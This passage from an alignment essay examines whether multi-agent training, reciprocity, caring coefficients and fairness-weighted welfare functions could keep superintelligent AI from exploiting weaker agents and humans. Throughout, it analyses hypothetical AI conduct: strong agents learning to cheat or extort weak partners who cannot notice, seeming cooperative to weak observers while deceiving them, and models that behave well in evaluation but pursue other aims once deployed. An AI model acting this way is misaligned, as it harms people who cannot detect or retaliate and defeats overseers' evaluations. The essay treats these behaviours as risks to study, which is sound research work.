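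An agent also doesn't need its partner to be happy. It could confine a weak agent and feed it just enough to keep getting tokens from it. The rule against stealing tokens doesn't prevent threats or tricks, and a cleverer agent would probably be better at both. If agents can create new agents, as in the foraging game of *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong agent could make its own partners.

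### Letting agents choose their partners

Weak agents are better protected if they can leave partners who treat them badly. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and Riedl (2021) simulated agents in conflict over a resource, including "bullies" who were sure to win any fight. When agents could choose whom to deal with, they isolated the bullies without organising a coalition, and cooperative conventions mostly recovered.

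Foley and colleagues report that this depended on two conditions. The other agents had to be able to choose their partners, and a bully's power had to depend on its accumulated winnings, so that isolation weakened it. It seems unsafe to assume that either condition would hold with a superintelligence. People might have no other partner to choose, and a system with its own power stations and factories could remain strong without any partners.

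*Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game* (2016) studied a game in which one agent proposes how to divide a resource with two others, who can reject its offer. When agents could not switch partners, offers shrank as selection for high scores became stronger. Switching helped fair agents do well, but it could hurt agents who held out for a better offer, because they could end up with nothing and lose their connections to other players. Being free to leave helps most when others want an agent as a partner, which may not be true of a weak agent.

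People, at least, don't seem to choose partners mainly for their ability. McKee and colleagues had 501 people play Coins with four kinds of agent. Each agent was either selfish or considerate, and either steady or clumsy. Half of the clumsy agents' chosen moves were replaced. In the last of three studies, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, rated its warmth and competence, and then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each extra point on the warmth score roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while the competence score made no significant difference.

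In the two earlier studies, where 200 people compared the agents directly, competence counted slightly against an agent, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. One possible reason is that an agent skilled at Coins is also skilled at taking the other player's coins. The result is encouraging for ozb, who wanted a world where intelligence is not the only route to success. But people made these choices, with a few dollars at stake and the option of playing alone. The study shows how agents might win people over, and we can't infer from it how a strong agent would choose between a useful partner and a useless one.

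Free choice can also produce cliques. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) considers agents who want only to be matched with their own type and, once they are, to maximise the pair's total payoff. It proves that such a type can prevail in the long run whatever game the agents play. If the strong recognised each other as a type, they could cooperate perfectly among themselves and ignore everyone else. The random visible traits in ozb's world would discourage cliques based on looks, but might not discourage cliques based on intelligence, because intelligence affects how much a partner can contribute.

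### Repaying good conduct

The best-known evidence that selfish players can learn to cooperate comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants submitted programs that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, the players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, outscored 13 other entries and a program that moved at random. It averaged about 504 points per 200-round match, compared with 600 for unbroken cooperation. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and tit-for-tat won again in a field of more than 60.

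The tournaments showed that reciprocity can succeed without a central authority. However, both players in every match had the same moves and payoffs, so each could punish the other equally well. A weak agent can't punish a strong one as effectively as the strong one can punish it.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a more thoughtful reciprocator. It tries to work out what the other player values, and gives weight to that player's payoff only as far as it believes that the other follows the same rule:

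$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j \, B_{ij}(U = U_i)$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of agent $i$, $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is the payoff of another agent $j$, and $B_{ij}(U = U_i)$ is how strongly $i$ believes, from 0 to 1, that $j$ has the same kind of utility function.

Suppose Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He initially thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she is a fellow reciprocator, so giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to him, and he gives. Alice then gets the same opportunity and keeps her money. If Bob thinks she is otherwise equally likely to be purely selfish or unconditionally kind, and that about one action in forty is an accident, his belief that she is a reciprocator falls to about 0.025, and he stops giving. If he had refused first, he would have allowed for the chance that she was retaliating.

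The researchers put these reciprocators in populations of ten with selfish and unconditionally kind agents, and let the more successful types spread. Every game had different costs, benefits and options. Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, they outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong. They also did well when no pair met twice, provided enough of the other agents could watch. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they beat tit-for-tat and related strategies under most conditions.

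None of these simulations gave some agents much more power than others. The formula is appealing because it doesn't include intelligence, so a dull reciprocator gets as much weight as a brilliant one. But an agent too simple to follow the rule gets almost no weight once the reciprocator learns this. The same happens to an agent that is kind to everyone, because unconditional kindness is a different rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator". An infant would fail this agent's test, and so might people if the strong system followed a version of the rule too complicated for us.

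### Organic alignment

Softmax, founded in San Francisco by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, has a research programme similar to ozb's idea. Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* described it at launch as a ten-person start-up, part research lab and part business. Softmax's *Align to flourish* says that "organic alignment" occurs when individuals who depend on each other come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. The model for this is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but both keep the organism alive.

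The company Softmax trains agents together in simple game-like worlds. It wants them to learn to align in small groups first. Each group would then act as a single, more capable agent in a larger group, and so on until the agents could join groups that include humans. Softmax contrasts this with alignment by rules or orders, which it thinks works worst when an AI is smarter than whoever is in charge.

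Specialised roles could make weak agents useful in a way that adding up agents' levels does not. A muscle cell can't do a liver cell's job however strong it becomes. But specialisation protects weak agents only as long as strong agents cannot learn every role, and an agent that can achieve goals in a wide range of environments is likely to learn most of them.

In a discussion in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear said that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, whereas failures of control from above look like coups. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* worried that AIs aligned with each other might come to see humans as parasites instead of useful parts of the whole. This is the same as the worry about cliques, and mutual dependence doesn't answer it if people contribute nothing that the AIs need.

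In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) makes Softmax's case using a popular online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If most people press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and moved towards red when they reasoned at length, though small changes in wording could alter the answers. Red is always safe for the person who presses it, so careful reasoning can lead an agent to abandon a kind habit that would have saved the people who pressed blue.

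The essay proposes "reinforcement learning from social evolution" as a remedy, in which agents train in worlds where bargaining, reputation and broken trust have real consequences. The essay describes a research direction and reports no training results.

### An argument that isolated training fails

In June 2026 a position paper made a broader case for training AI among other agents. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use "solipsistic" for systems whose designers treat the world as a fixed source of data and feedback. Their argument goes roughly like this:

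1. Most AI development trains and tests systems against targets that do not respond to them.
2. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour in response.
3. The harder the system exploits old patterns, the faster others adapt and make those patterns useless.
4. Predicting all these reactions in advance is not feasible, and acting on such predictions without people's participation would not be legitimate.
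5. A superintelligence built this way is therefore unlikely to be cooperative.

In one hypothetical case, three rival booking systems learn to make phantom restaurant reservations, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Each system has done its job, but hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty.

This is an argument, not an experiment, and the third step is its weak point for our question. Exploitation defeats itself only if the victims can adapt in time. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers can change a system in days, while people need months or years to develop new skills, laws and customs. A superintelligence might get everything it wanted from people before they could respond. The argument gives AIs a better reason to cooperate with other fast-moving AIs than to look after us.

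The paper is more useful in explaining when competition leads to cooperation. Agents must deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, reputations must be tracked and cheats punished, and selection must have time to work before too much damage builds up. Trivedi and colleagues think real AI deployment often doesn't meet these conditions, since many dealings are anonymous and a company can retrain a system or hide who runs it. ozb's world would meet them because its designer builds them in, but agents could still learn the wrong lesson.

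### Cheating those who cannot retaliate

A commenter on *half baked alignment idea* pointed out that some successful strategies are mostly tit-for-tat but defect whenever they can get away with it. Several entrants in Axelrod's second tournament tried this. One program, called Tester, defected at the start. If the other player retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it kept taking advantage. Axelrod found that such programs did well against easygoing opponents but not very well overall, because enough of the others retaliated.

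In a world with many weak agents, there would be more victims. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player that cheats a tit-for-tat partner once gets 5 instead of 3. If the partner notices, it retaliates in the next round, and the cheat gets 0 instead of 3 before cooperation resumes. If the partner doesn't notice, the cheat loses nothing. When the partner notices with probability $r$, the expected gain from cheating is

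$$2 - 3r$$

Cheating therefore increases average reward whenever $r$ is below two thirds. A strong agent loses 0.7 on average by cheating an equal who notices 90% of the time, and gains 0.5 by cheating a weak agent who notices half the time. An agent trained on reward alone would learn to be honest with its equals and to cheat the weak, which is the opposite of what ozb wants.

Witnesses can help, because $r$ then becomes the chance that anyone able to punish the cheater finds out. The smarter newcomer is meant to be such a witness, even if it arrives late and has to reconstruct what happened. But a strong agent can learn which victims have no friends and leave no records. More witnesses make cheating rarer in training without giving the agent any objection to cheating itself.

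A strong agent may also be able to train the weak agents it exploits. In opponent shaping, a machine-learning technique, one agent acts to steer how another learns. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that this can induce cooperation but can also be used for extortion. Weak agents that learn by trial and error could learn to accept a bad deal because the strong agent makes every alternative worse.

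People felt some of this temptation in Coins. One player told McKee and colleagues that an agent "wasn't very smart", which made its coins easy to steal, and admitted to feeling bad about it. The player stole the coins despite this guilt, which the formula above leaves out. It would be useful to know how to train an agent to feel guilt, or to act as though it did.

### Misread signals

Tit-for-tat reacts badly to mistakes. A commenter gave the example of an AI that sees someone pat a friend on the back and takes it for an attack. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one misreads a move, it retaliates, and the two then take turns punishing each other until another mistake happens to stop them. However rare the mistakes are, in the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3.

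Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that their reciprocator tolerated mistaken actions much better than mistaken observations. When agents met only once and everyone watched, cooperation could survive with more than 20% of actions going wrong, but selfish agents took over once about 7.5% of observations were wrong. Everyone sees an accident the same way, whereas a misperception leaves agents with different beliefs about who deserves what. Agents of very different intelligence would probably misunderstand each other often.

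More forgiveness would help, and ozb wanted a strong bias towards cooperation, but forgiveness also makes cheating worthwhile. If the equally capable agent, which notices 90% of cheating, forgives a third of what it notices, the effective $r$ is 0.6, and cheating gains 0.2 on average instead of losing 0.7. Weak agents need more forgiveness from strong ones than they can safely offer in return.

The same commenter asked why we would want an AI that hurts people when it thinks they have misbehaved, and suggested one that never hurts people. Reciprocity can't produce such an AI, because it relies on the threat of withdrawing cooperation to make agents behave well.

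### Deceiving and detecting

Agents in this world do well by convincing others that they are cooperative. A commenter predicted an arms race in which agents find new ways to deceive, others learn to detect them, and all end up both deceitful and suspicious. ozb accepted that there would be an arms race, as there is among humans, but argued that agents who escaped it and really cooperated would do better still. Altruism is hard to fake, so evolution has given people some real altruism.

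This is a reasonable account of how equals come to be honest. An agent watched closely for years by another just as clever may well find being kind easier than pretending. But a less intelligent observer is much easier to fool, so strong agents might become truly cooperative towards each other while learning only to seem cooperative towards weak ones.

Agarwal concedes that in a world of many AIs, an arms race might make agents improve faster at defecting and hiding their motives. Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar problem in training language models, where a capable model can appear cooperative during an evaluation but pursue something else once deployed.

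One commenter proposed letting agents inspect complete logs of each other's actions and thoughts. Another replied that if we could tell good thoughts from bad ones that reliably, we could train an AI to have good thoughts directly, without the simulation. ozb wanted the agents to judge each other by their behaviour rather than rely on reading minds. ozb agreed that some deception would always remain, but said this was the only approach ozb had found in which deception did not overwhelm the attempt at alignment.

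Researchers could test that claim on a small scale. They would pair a trained strong agent with a weak partner that cannot notice cheating, remove the witnesses, let the strong agent learn that no newcomer is coming, and count how often it cheats.

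## Putting other agents' welfare into the reward

If a strong agent's reward includes only its own payoff, it loses nothing by cheating a partner who cannot notice. Designers can change this by adding a fraction of the partner's payoff to the agent's reward. With Axelrod's payoffs, cheating once unnoticed gains the agent 2 points and loses the victim 3. If the agent's reward also includes the victim's payoff multiplied by $c$, cheating changes that reward by $2 - 3c$. Cheating therefore lowers the agent's reward when $c$ is above two thirds, even with no witnesses and no prospect of revenge.

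### The caring coefficient

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, call a number like $c$ a "caring coefficient". In their basic setting, an agent does a job and leaves, and other agents then have to live with whatever it left behind. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, write the agent's reward in a general form:

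$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 \, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the job goes on} \\ \alpha_1 \, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \, \alpha_2 \, F(\mathcal{V}, P, s') & \text{if } s' \text{ ends the job} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the agent takes action $a$, and $r_1$ is the original reward for doing the job. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count, respectively, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of value functions $V$, each of which takes a situation and returns the total reward that someone can expect from then on. $P$ gives the probability that each function is correct, and $F$ combines them into a single number. The agent is selfish when $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, and it ignores its own reward when $\alpha_1 = 0$.

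A value function can represent one agent, one guess about what an agent wants, or several agents grouped together, so the acting agent doesn't need to know how many others there are. Someone still has to supply the value functions, and the researchers say they have not addressed how to get realistic ones.

The choice of $F$ matters a great deal. Suppose the strong system at the solar plant is finishing a job and can leave the wiring in one of three states. The table shows what the other two systems can expect in each state, and the score that state gets under three versions of $F$ when each system's value function has a probability of one half.

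| How the strong system leaves the plant | Middling system | Weak system | Expected value | Worst case | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Rewired to suit the middling system | 12 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Rewired to suit the weak system | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |

The expected value, $\sum_V P(V) \, V(s')$, is highest for the middling system. The worst case, which is the lowest $V(s')$ over every $V$ with nonzero probability, is highest for the weak one. The last column averages the values after replacing each one with the starting value if that is lower, so the agent loses reward for making anyone worse off but gains none for making them better off. Under this rule, the agent leaves the wiring alone. An agent like this might not do much damage, but it also wouldn't help someone who was already starving.

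Designers can also give each agent $i$ its own coefficient, which replaces $\alpha_2 F$ with

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij}) \, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

where $V^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$-th guess about agent $i$'s value function and $P(V_{ij})$ is its probability. Equal coefficients are the natural choice for a capability-neutral objective. The 2024 paper also suggests larger coefficients for those who expect less, which is a form of inequality aversion.

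Another version rewards the agent only for the lowest value of $\alpha_i$ times agent $i$'s expected return, so raising a coefficient to protect an agent can backfire. Suppose both coefficients start at 1, the middling system has an expected return of 4 and the weak one has 2. If a designer triples the weak system's coefficient, the products become 4 and 6, and the strong system is no longer rewarded for helping the weak one. If the returns were −4 and −2, the products would be −4 and −6, and tripling the coefficient would help the weak system as intended.

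### Experiments in grid worlds

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rewards in a small grid world that resembles Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. They lose a point for every step. In one experiment, the second agent arrived after the first had finished. When the coefficient $\alpha_2$ was 0, the first agent kept the key, so the second could not make its box. With a small positive coefficient, the first agent put the key back before leaving. With larger ones, it also carried spare materials to the factory for the second agent, losing an extra 12 points to bring the wood, and left the key near the door where the second agent would enter. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle value of the coefficient.

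In another experiment both agents worked at the same time. The caring agent learned, while the other followed a fixed script.

| Coefficient on the other agent | What the caring agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

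Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so it is worth doing once the coefficient exceeds 1/90. Going second lowers the caring agent's reward by 8 points and saves the other agent 8, so it is worth doing only if the coefficient exceeds 1.

A little concern therefore achieved a lot, because the caring agent gave up little reward by helping. This is encouraging if a superintelligence could also protect people while giving up little. But an agent with a coefficient of 0.012 would still take 80 points from someone else to gain 1 for itself. The scripted agent could not reward help or punish harm, so reciprocity does not explain the caring agent's behaviour. However, both agents had the same task, and nobody tested whether an agent would still care about the other if their capabilities differed widely.

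A high coefficient can cause trouble too. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to agent 2, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If it gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0, it crosses the garden. At 1, it walks around. At 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the long way as well. It builds the fence only at 10 because stopping one trespass is then worth 200 points to it, compared with 20 at a coefficient of 1.

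If others' prospects enter the reward only when the job ends, an agent that expects to leave others worse off can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if every step gives the agent a negative reward, the future isn't discounted, and some policy is guaranteed to finish. The basic version also ignores any suffering during the job that has no lasting effect. The version for simultaneous agents corrects this by adding the others' rewards at every step. The formula also allows a negative coefficient on others' welfare, which would reward the agent for doing harm.

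### Degrees of cooperation and altruistic regret

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses a similar coefficient to describe how cooperative an agent is. One agent maximises $V_1 + \alpha V_2$ and the other maximises $V_2 + \beta V_1$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are their expected returns and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1. An agent with a coefficient of 0 is selfish, and one with a coefficient of 1 counts the other's return as much as its own. Unlike the fence-builder, neither agent would accept a loss larger than the other's gain.

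Baumann proposes that each agent set its coefficient to match its estimate of the other's, a gradual form of tit-for-tat, and leaves the experiments to future work. One way to estimate the other agent's coefficient is to measure how much reward its behaviour has brought, but a cooperative agent can score low on this measure because it is weak. Suppose a strong system would expect 2 points a day from a selfish partner and 8 from a fully cooperative one, and a devoted but weak partner can bring it only 3. Interpolating linearly, the strong system would estimate the partner's coefficient as 1/6 instead of 1. It could avoid this mistake by asking what a cooperative agent of that ability would do, but Baumann regards inferring cooperativeness from actions as very difficult in general. A coefficient that designers fix in advance doesn't depend on this estimate.

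Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, drop the AI's own payoff from the measure and look only at its partner's. Their "altruistic regret" is how far the partner falls short of a benchmark over $T$ rounds:

$$R^{\text{alt}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( G^{*} - G_t \right)$$

$G_t$ is the partner's payoff in round $t$. To find the benchmark $G^{*}$, they take all the Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. They discard any equilibrium that is worse for both sides than another, then choose the remaining one that is worst for the partner.

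Suppose two equilibria remain, one giving the partner 0.8 a round and the other 0.3. The benchmark is the lower value, 0.3. If the partner gets 0.2 a round for ten rounds, the AI's altruistic regret is 1. If the partner gets 0.3 a round, the regret is zero, even though 0.8 was possible. The benchmark is only a minimum, and it depends on the partner's bargaining position. If one of the remaining equilibria gives a strong agent nearly everything, a weak partner can end up with almost nothing while the strong agent has no altruistic regret.

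Çelikok and colleagues had in mind workplace assistants, which users can stop using. They prove that an assistant can keep its expected regret low by imitating human colleagues until it has learned what its partner prefers, then committing to a strategy whose best reply is good for the partner. The proof assumes that the partner adapts sensibly to whatever the AI does and that there are enough recorded examples. The number of examples required grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase.

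### Why equal coefficients are not enough

An objective that adds up all agents' welfare, each with a coefficient of 1, passes the capability swap test. The more capable agents may still end up with all the resources, because agents differ in conversion efficiency, the amount of welfare they get from one unit of resource.

Suppose the plant has 100 units of power to divide between A and B. Each unit of power gives A 1 unit of welfare or B 10. Five impartial rules divide the power as follows.

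| Rule | $k$ | A's power | B's power | A's welfare | B's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum of welfares | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Maximise the sum of square roots | 1/2 | 9 | 91 | 9 | 909 |
| Maximise the sum of logarithms | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Minimise the sum of reciprocals | 2 | 76 | 24 | 76 | 240 |
| Raise the worst-off | Infinite | 91 | 9 | 91 | 91 |

All five belong to one family, isoelastic welfare, which has a single parameter $k$ for inequality aversion:

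$$W = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-k}}{1-k} \quad (k \neq 1), \qquad W = \sum_i \ln u_i \quad (k = 1)$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s welfare. Engineers know the family as alpha-fairness and use it to share out bandwidth. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, argue that AI systems should maximise functions of this general kind when they decide on matters like mortgage loans, and *$\alpha$-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses alpha-fairness as the shared goal of several learning agents.

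We can work out the division for any $k$. If agent $i$ gets $a_i$ units of welfare from each unit of power and receives $x_i$ units, its welfare is $a_i x_i$. One more unit of power then raises $W$ by

$$a_i \, (a_i x_i)^{-k} = a_i^{1-k} \, x_i^{-k}$$

At the best division, an extra unit must be worth the same whichever agent gets it, since otherwise moving some power would raise $W$. With $a_A = 1$ and $a_B = 10$, this means $x_A^{-k} = 10^{1-k} x_B^{-k}$, and so

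$$\frac{x_B}{x_A} = 10^{(1-k)/k}$$

When $k$ is below 1, the exponent is positive and the more efficient agent gets more power, with B's share approaching 100% as $k$ falls towards 0. When $k$ is above 1, the less efficient agent gets more, and the ratio approaches 1/10 as $k$ grows. Efficiency makes no difference only at $k = 1$, where the exponent is zero. This is true of the logarithm because $\ln(10 x_B)$ is $\ln 10 + \ln x_B$, and adding a constant to the total doesn't change which division is best.

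The same result follows from an exchange rate that *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) gives for the family. A gain of one unit for a worse-off agent with welfare $u_i$ makes up for a loss of $(u_j/u_i)^k$ units by a better-off agent with welfare $u_j$. At an even split, B has ten times A's welfare, so with $k = 1$ a gain of 1 for A makes up for a loss of 10 by B. Moving one unit of power from B to A has that effect, so there is no reason to move power in either direction.

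If B upgrades itself to get 1,000 units of welfare from each unit of power, A's share under the square-root rule falls from 9 units to 0.1. Any rule with $k$ below 1 therefore gives a capable system more power if it makes itself more efficient. A rule with $k$ above 1 gives it more power if it hides its efficiency. If B could appear no more efficient than A, it would get 50 units under the worst-off rule instead of 9.

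The logarithm avoids both problems only if welfare is proportional to power and starts from zero. Suppose B already has 100 units of welfare from another source. The logarithmic rule then gives A 55 units of power and B 45. If B's efficiency were 1 instead of 10, the rule would give A all 100, so the split depends on efficiency again. The logarithm is also undefined for negative welfare, which is awkward if any of the agents can suffer badly.

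The logarithm also does not protect an agent from being outnumbered. Against ten agents who are no more efficient than A, every rule in the table with $k$ above 0 gives A about 9 units. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for seeming to confuse many minds together outweighing a person with a single mind doing so. A designer who used a logarithm to deal with a single efficient mind would still need a rule for copies and newly created agents.

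### Whether the less efficient should get more

The economist Amartya Sen objected to distributing resources to maximise total utility long before anyone applied the idea to digital minds. In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximising total utility would mean giving the pleasure-wizard the larger income, so the disabled person would have less income as well as getting less utility from any given amount.

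The problem remains even if each extra unit of income adds less utility than the last. Suppose the disabled person's utility is the square root of their income and the pleasure-wizard's is twice the square root. An even split of 100 gives them utilities of about 7 and 14. Total utility is highest when the disabled person gets 20 and the pleasure-wizard 80, for utilities of about 4.5 and 18.

Sen's objection concerns people who have less utility and also gain less from each extra unit of money. Not all disadvantaged people are like this. Someone badly off may gain more than anyone else from a little extra money, and then a utilitarian would give it to them. Sen adds that if everyone had the same utility function, maximising the sum would produce equality, but only by accident.

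The logarithmic rule doesn't fully answer Sen. It gives the disabled person half the money, which still leaves them with half the pleasure-wizard's utility. To compensate for the disadvantage, a designer would need $k$ above 1. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* makes a related criticism of a standard argument for $k = 1$. That argument assumes that rescaling one agent's utility shouldn't affect the ranking of outcomes, which arguably rules out the comparisons needed to judge fairness.

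Neutrality about capability could therefore mean that capability doesn't affect how much power an agent gets, or that it doesn't affect how well off the agent ends up. Nobody knows whether people would be less efficient than a superintelligence, so the logarithm is safer than $k$ above 1. If people were less efficient, $k$ above 1 would give them most of the resources. But if some AI needed 1,000 times as much power as a person for each unit of welfare, raising the worst-off would give that AI 99.9% of the power.

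### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

B is a mild version of the utility monster. Nozick meant the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human life, but pointed out that a large enough population has the same effect.

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than humans in two ways. A "super-beneficiary" is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" has interests that count for more because of its higher moral status. An objective with equal coefficients gives super-patients no extra weight, but it still favors super-beneficiaries because they get more well-being from the same resources.

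They discuss how intense experiences could be, as well as fast copying, low running costs and easily satisfied preferences. For our ancestors, a few moments in a fire could end any chance of reproducing, whereas no single meal mattered nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains much more intense than our best pleasures. An engineer would not have to keep that imbalance and could perhaps build minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains.

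The welfare that resources can produce also depends on the size of the minds they run. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources it needs, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best. The argument is speculative, since nobody knows how welfare depends on a mind's size, but it doesn't rely on any one route being possible.

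Non-utilitarian principles can also shift resources from humans to digital minds. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds qualify. If they keep multiplying, the payment eventually falls below what a human needs to live. If the government instead aims to give equal benefits, the money that would support one day of human life might go to a year of digital life.

As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would get about 99.99% of what they hoped for. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth, so most humans might find the outcome at least 90% as good as keeping everything. The square-root rule would produce nearly the same split between one human and one digital mind that was 10,000 times as efficient. If the digital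 mind were a million times as efficient, the human share under that rule would fall to 0.0001%, while a guaranteed share would stay at 0.01%.

The guarantee is a limit on the objective and doesn't come from adding up welfare. It also has to hold when humans are outnumbered and outpaced. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it, but people's safety would then again depend on what those minds care about.

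### Comparing welfare between unlike minds

We assumed that B really gets ten times as much welfare as A from each unit of power. With people and machines, someone would have to establish this, and it isn't clear how. Alamdari and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their method, noting that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that it may be difficult to choose coefficients that correct for this.

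As Shulman and Bostrom explain, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, changes none of its choices. So its choices show how strongly it wants one thing compared with another, but not whether it wants something more strongly than another agent does.

Designers could put everyone on a common scale, with 0 for each agent's worst outcome and 1 for its best. In the example, A's welfare runs from 0 to 100 and B's from 0 to 1,000, so after rescaling, each agent's number is its share of the power. Every rule with $k$ above 0 then gives each of them 50 units, and the sum is the same for every division, so differences in efficiency no longer matter. Shulman and Bostrom object that a thermostat would get as much weight as a complex mind. The method also ignores the emotional signs we use to judge how much people want things, and powerful agents might refuse to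 cooperate. Weights based on bargaining power would satisfy the powerful, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

Learning utilities from behaviour can even bring capability back in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model, in which the probability of choosing an option $c$ is proportional to

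$$\exp(\beta \, U(c))$$

where $U(c)$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ (unrelated to Baumann's coefficient) is how reliably the agent picks what it prefers. Only the product of $\beta$ and $U$ affects the choices. Suppose two systems each prefer one option to another by 1 unit of utility, but the strong one has a $\beta$ of 3 and the weak one has a $\beta$ of 1. The strong system picks the better option about 95% of the time and the weak one 73%. An observer who assumes that both are equally reliable will conclude that the strong system cares three times as much. Its skill at choosing has turned into extra weight, though the designer gave both systems the same coefficient.

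Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that preferring simple explanations won't always distinguish a person who pursues a goal from one who consistently acts against the opposite goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one number can capture what people value, because some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone affected negotiates. This removes the need to add up welfare, but infants and animals can't negotiate, so someone would have to speak for them.

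Sen points out that choosing each agent's units so that equal gains always have equal moral importance would make maximising the sum right by definition, but would only move the dispute into the choice of units. A designer who sets B's scale at a tenth of its natural size has decided how much B matters, just as they would by setting a caring coefficient.

### Maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed maternal care, which expects no return, as a model for AI. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he said that a mother with her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. CNN reported that he wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than they are. He also said he didn't know how to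 do this technically.

The proposal specifies that the strong should care for the weak. It implies that the coefficient should be high and not depend on what the weak can offer, and that the baby's signals should strongly affect what the mother does. It specifies little about what the mother should maximise. A mother who cares about her child's pleasure will behave differently from one who cares about its health or its independence, and most children eventually make their own decisions.

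Human mothers also care much more about their own children than about other people's. An AI that copied this might sacrifice strangers for its owner or the company that built it. Such an objective could pass the capability swap, since a mother may love a dull child as much as a bright one, but it would fail the check that swaps two agents' welfares. Instincts can also be fooled, as when a reed warbler keeps feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed her eggs out of the nest, because the chick gives the signals she responds to.

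Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. This is a serious objection to treating adults as babies, and adding a caring coefficient doesn't resolve it unless the measure of welfare includes being able to run one's own life. Emmett Shear, whose work on organic alignment has similar aims, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI. His approach is more respectful, but collaboration is hardest to sustain when one side has nothing to contribute, which is the case Hinton was worried about.

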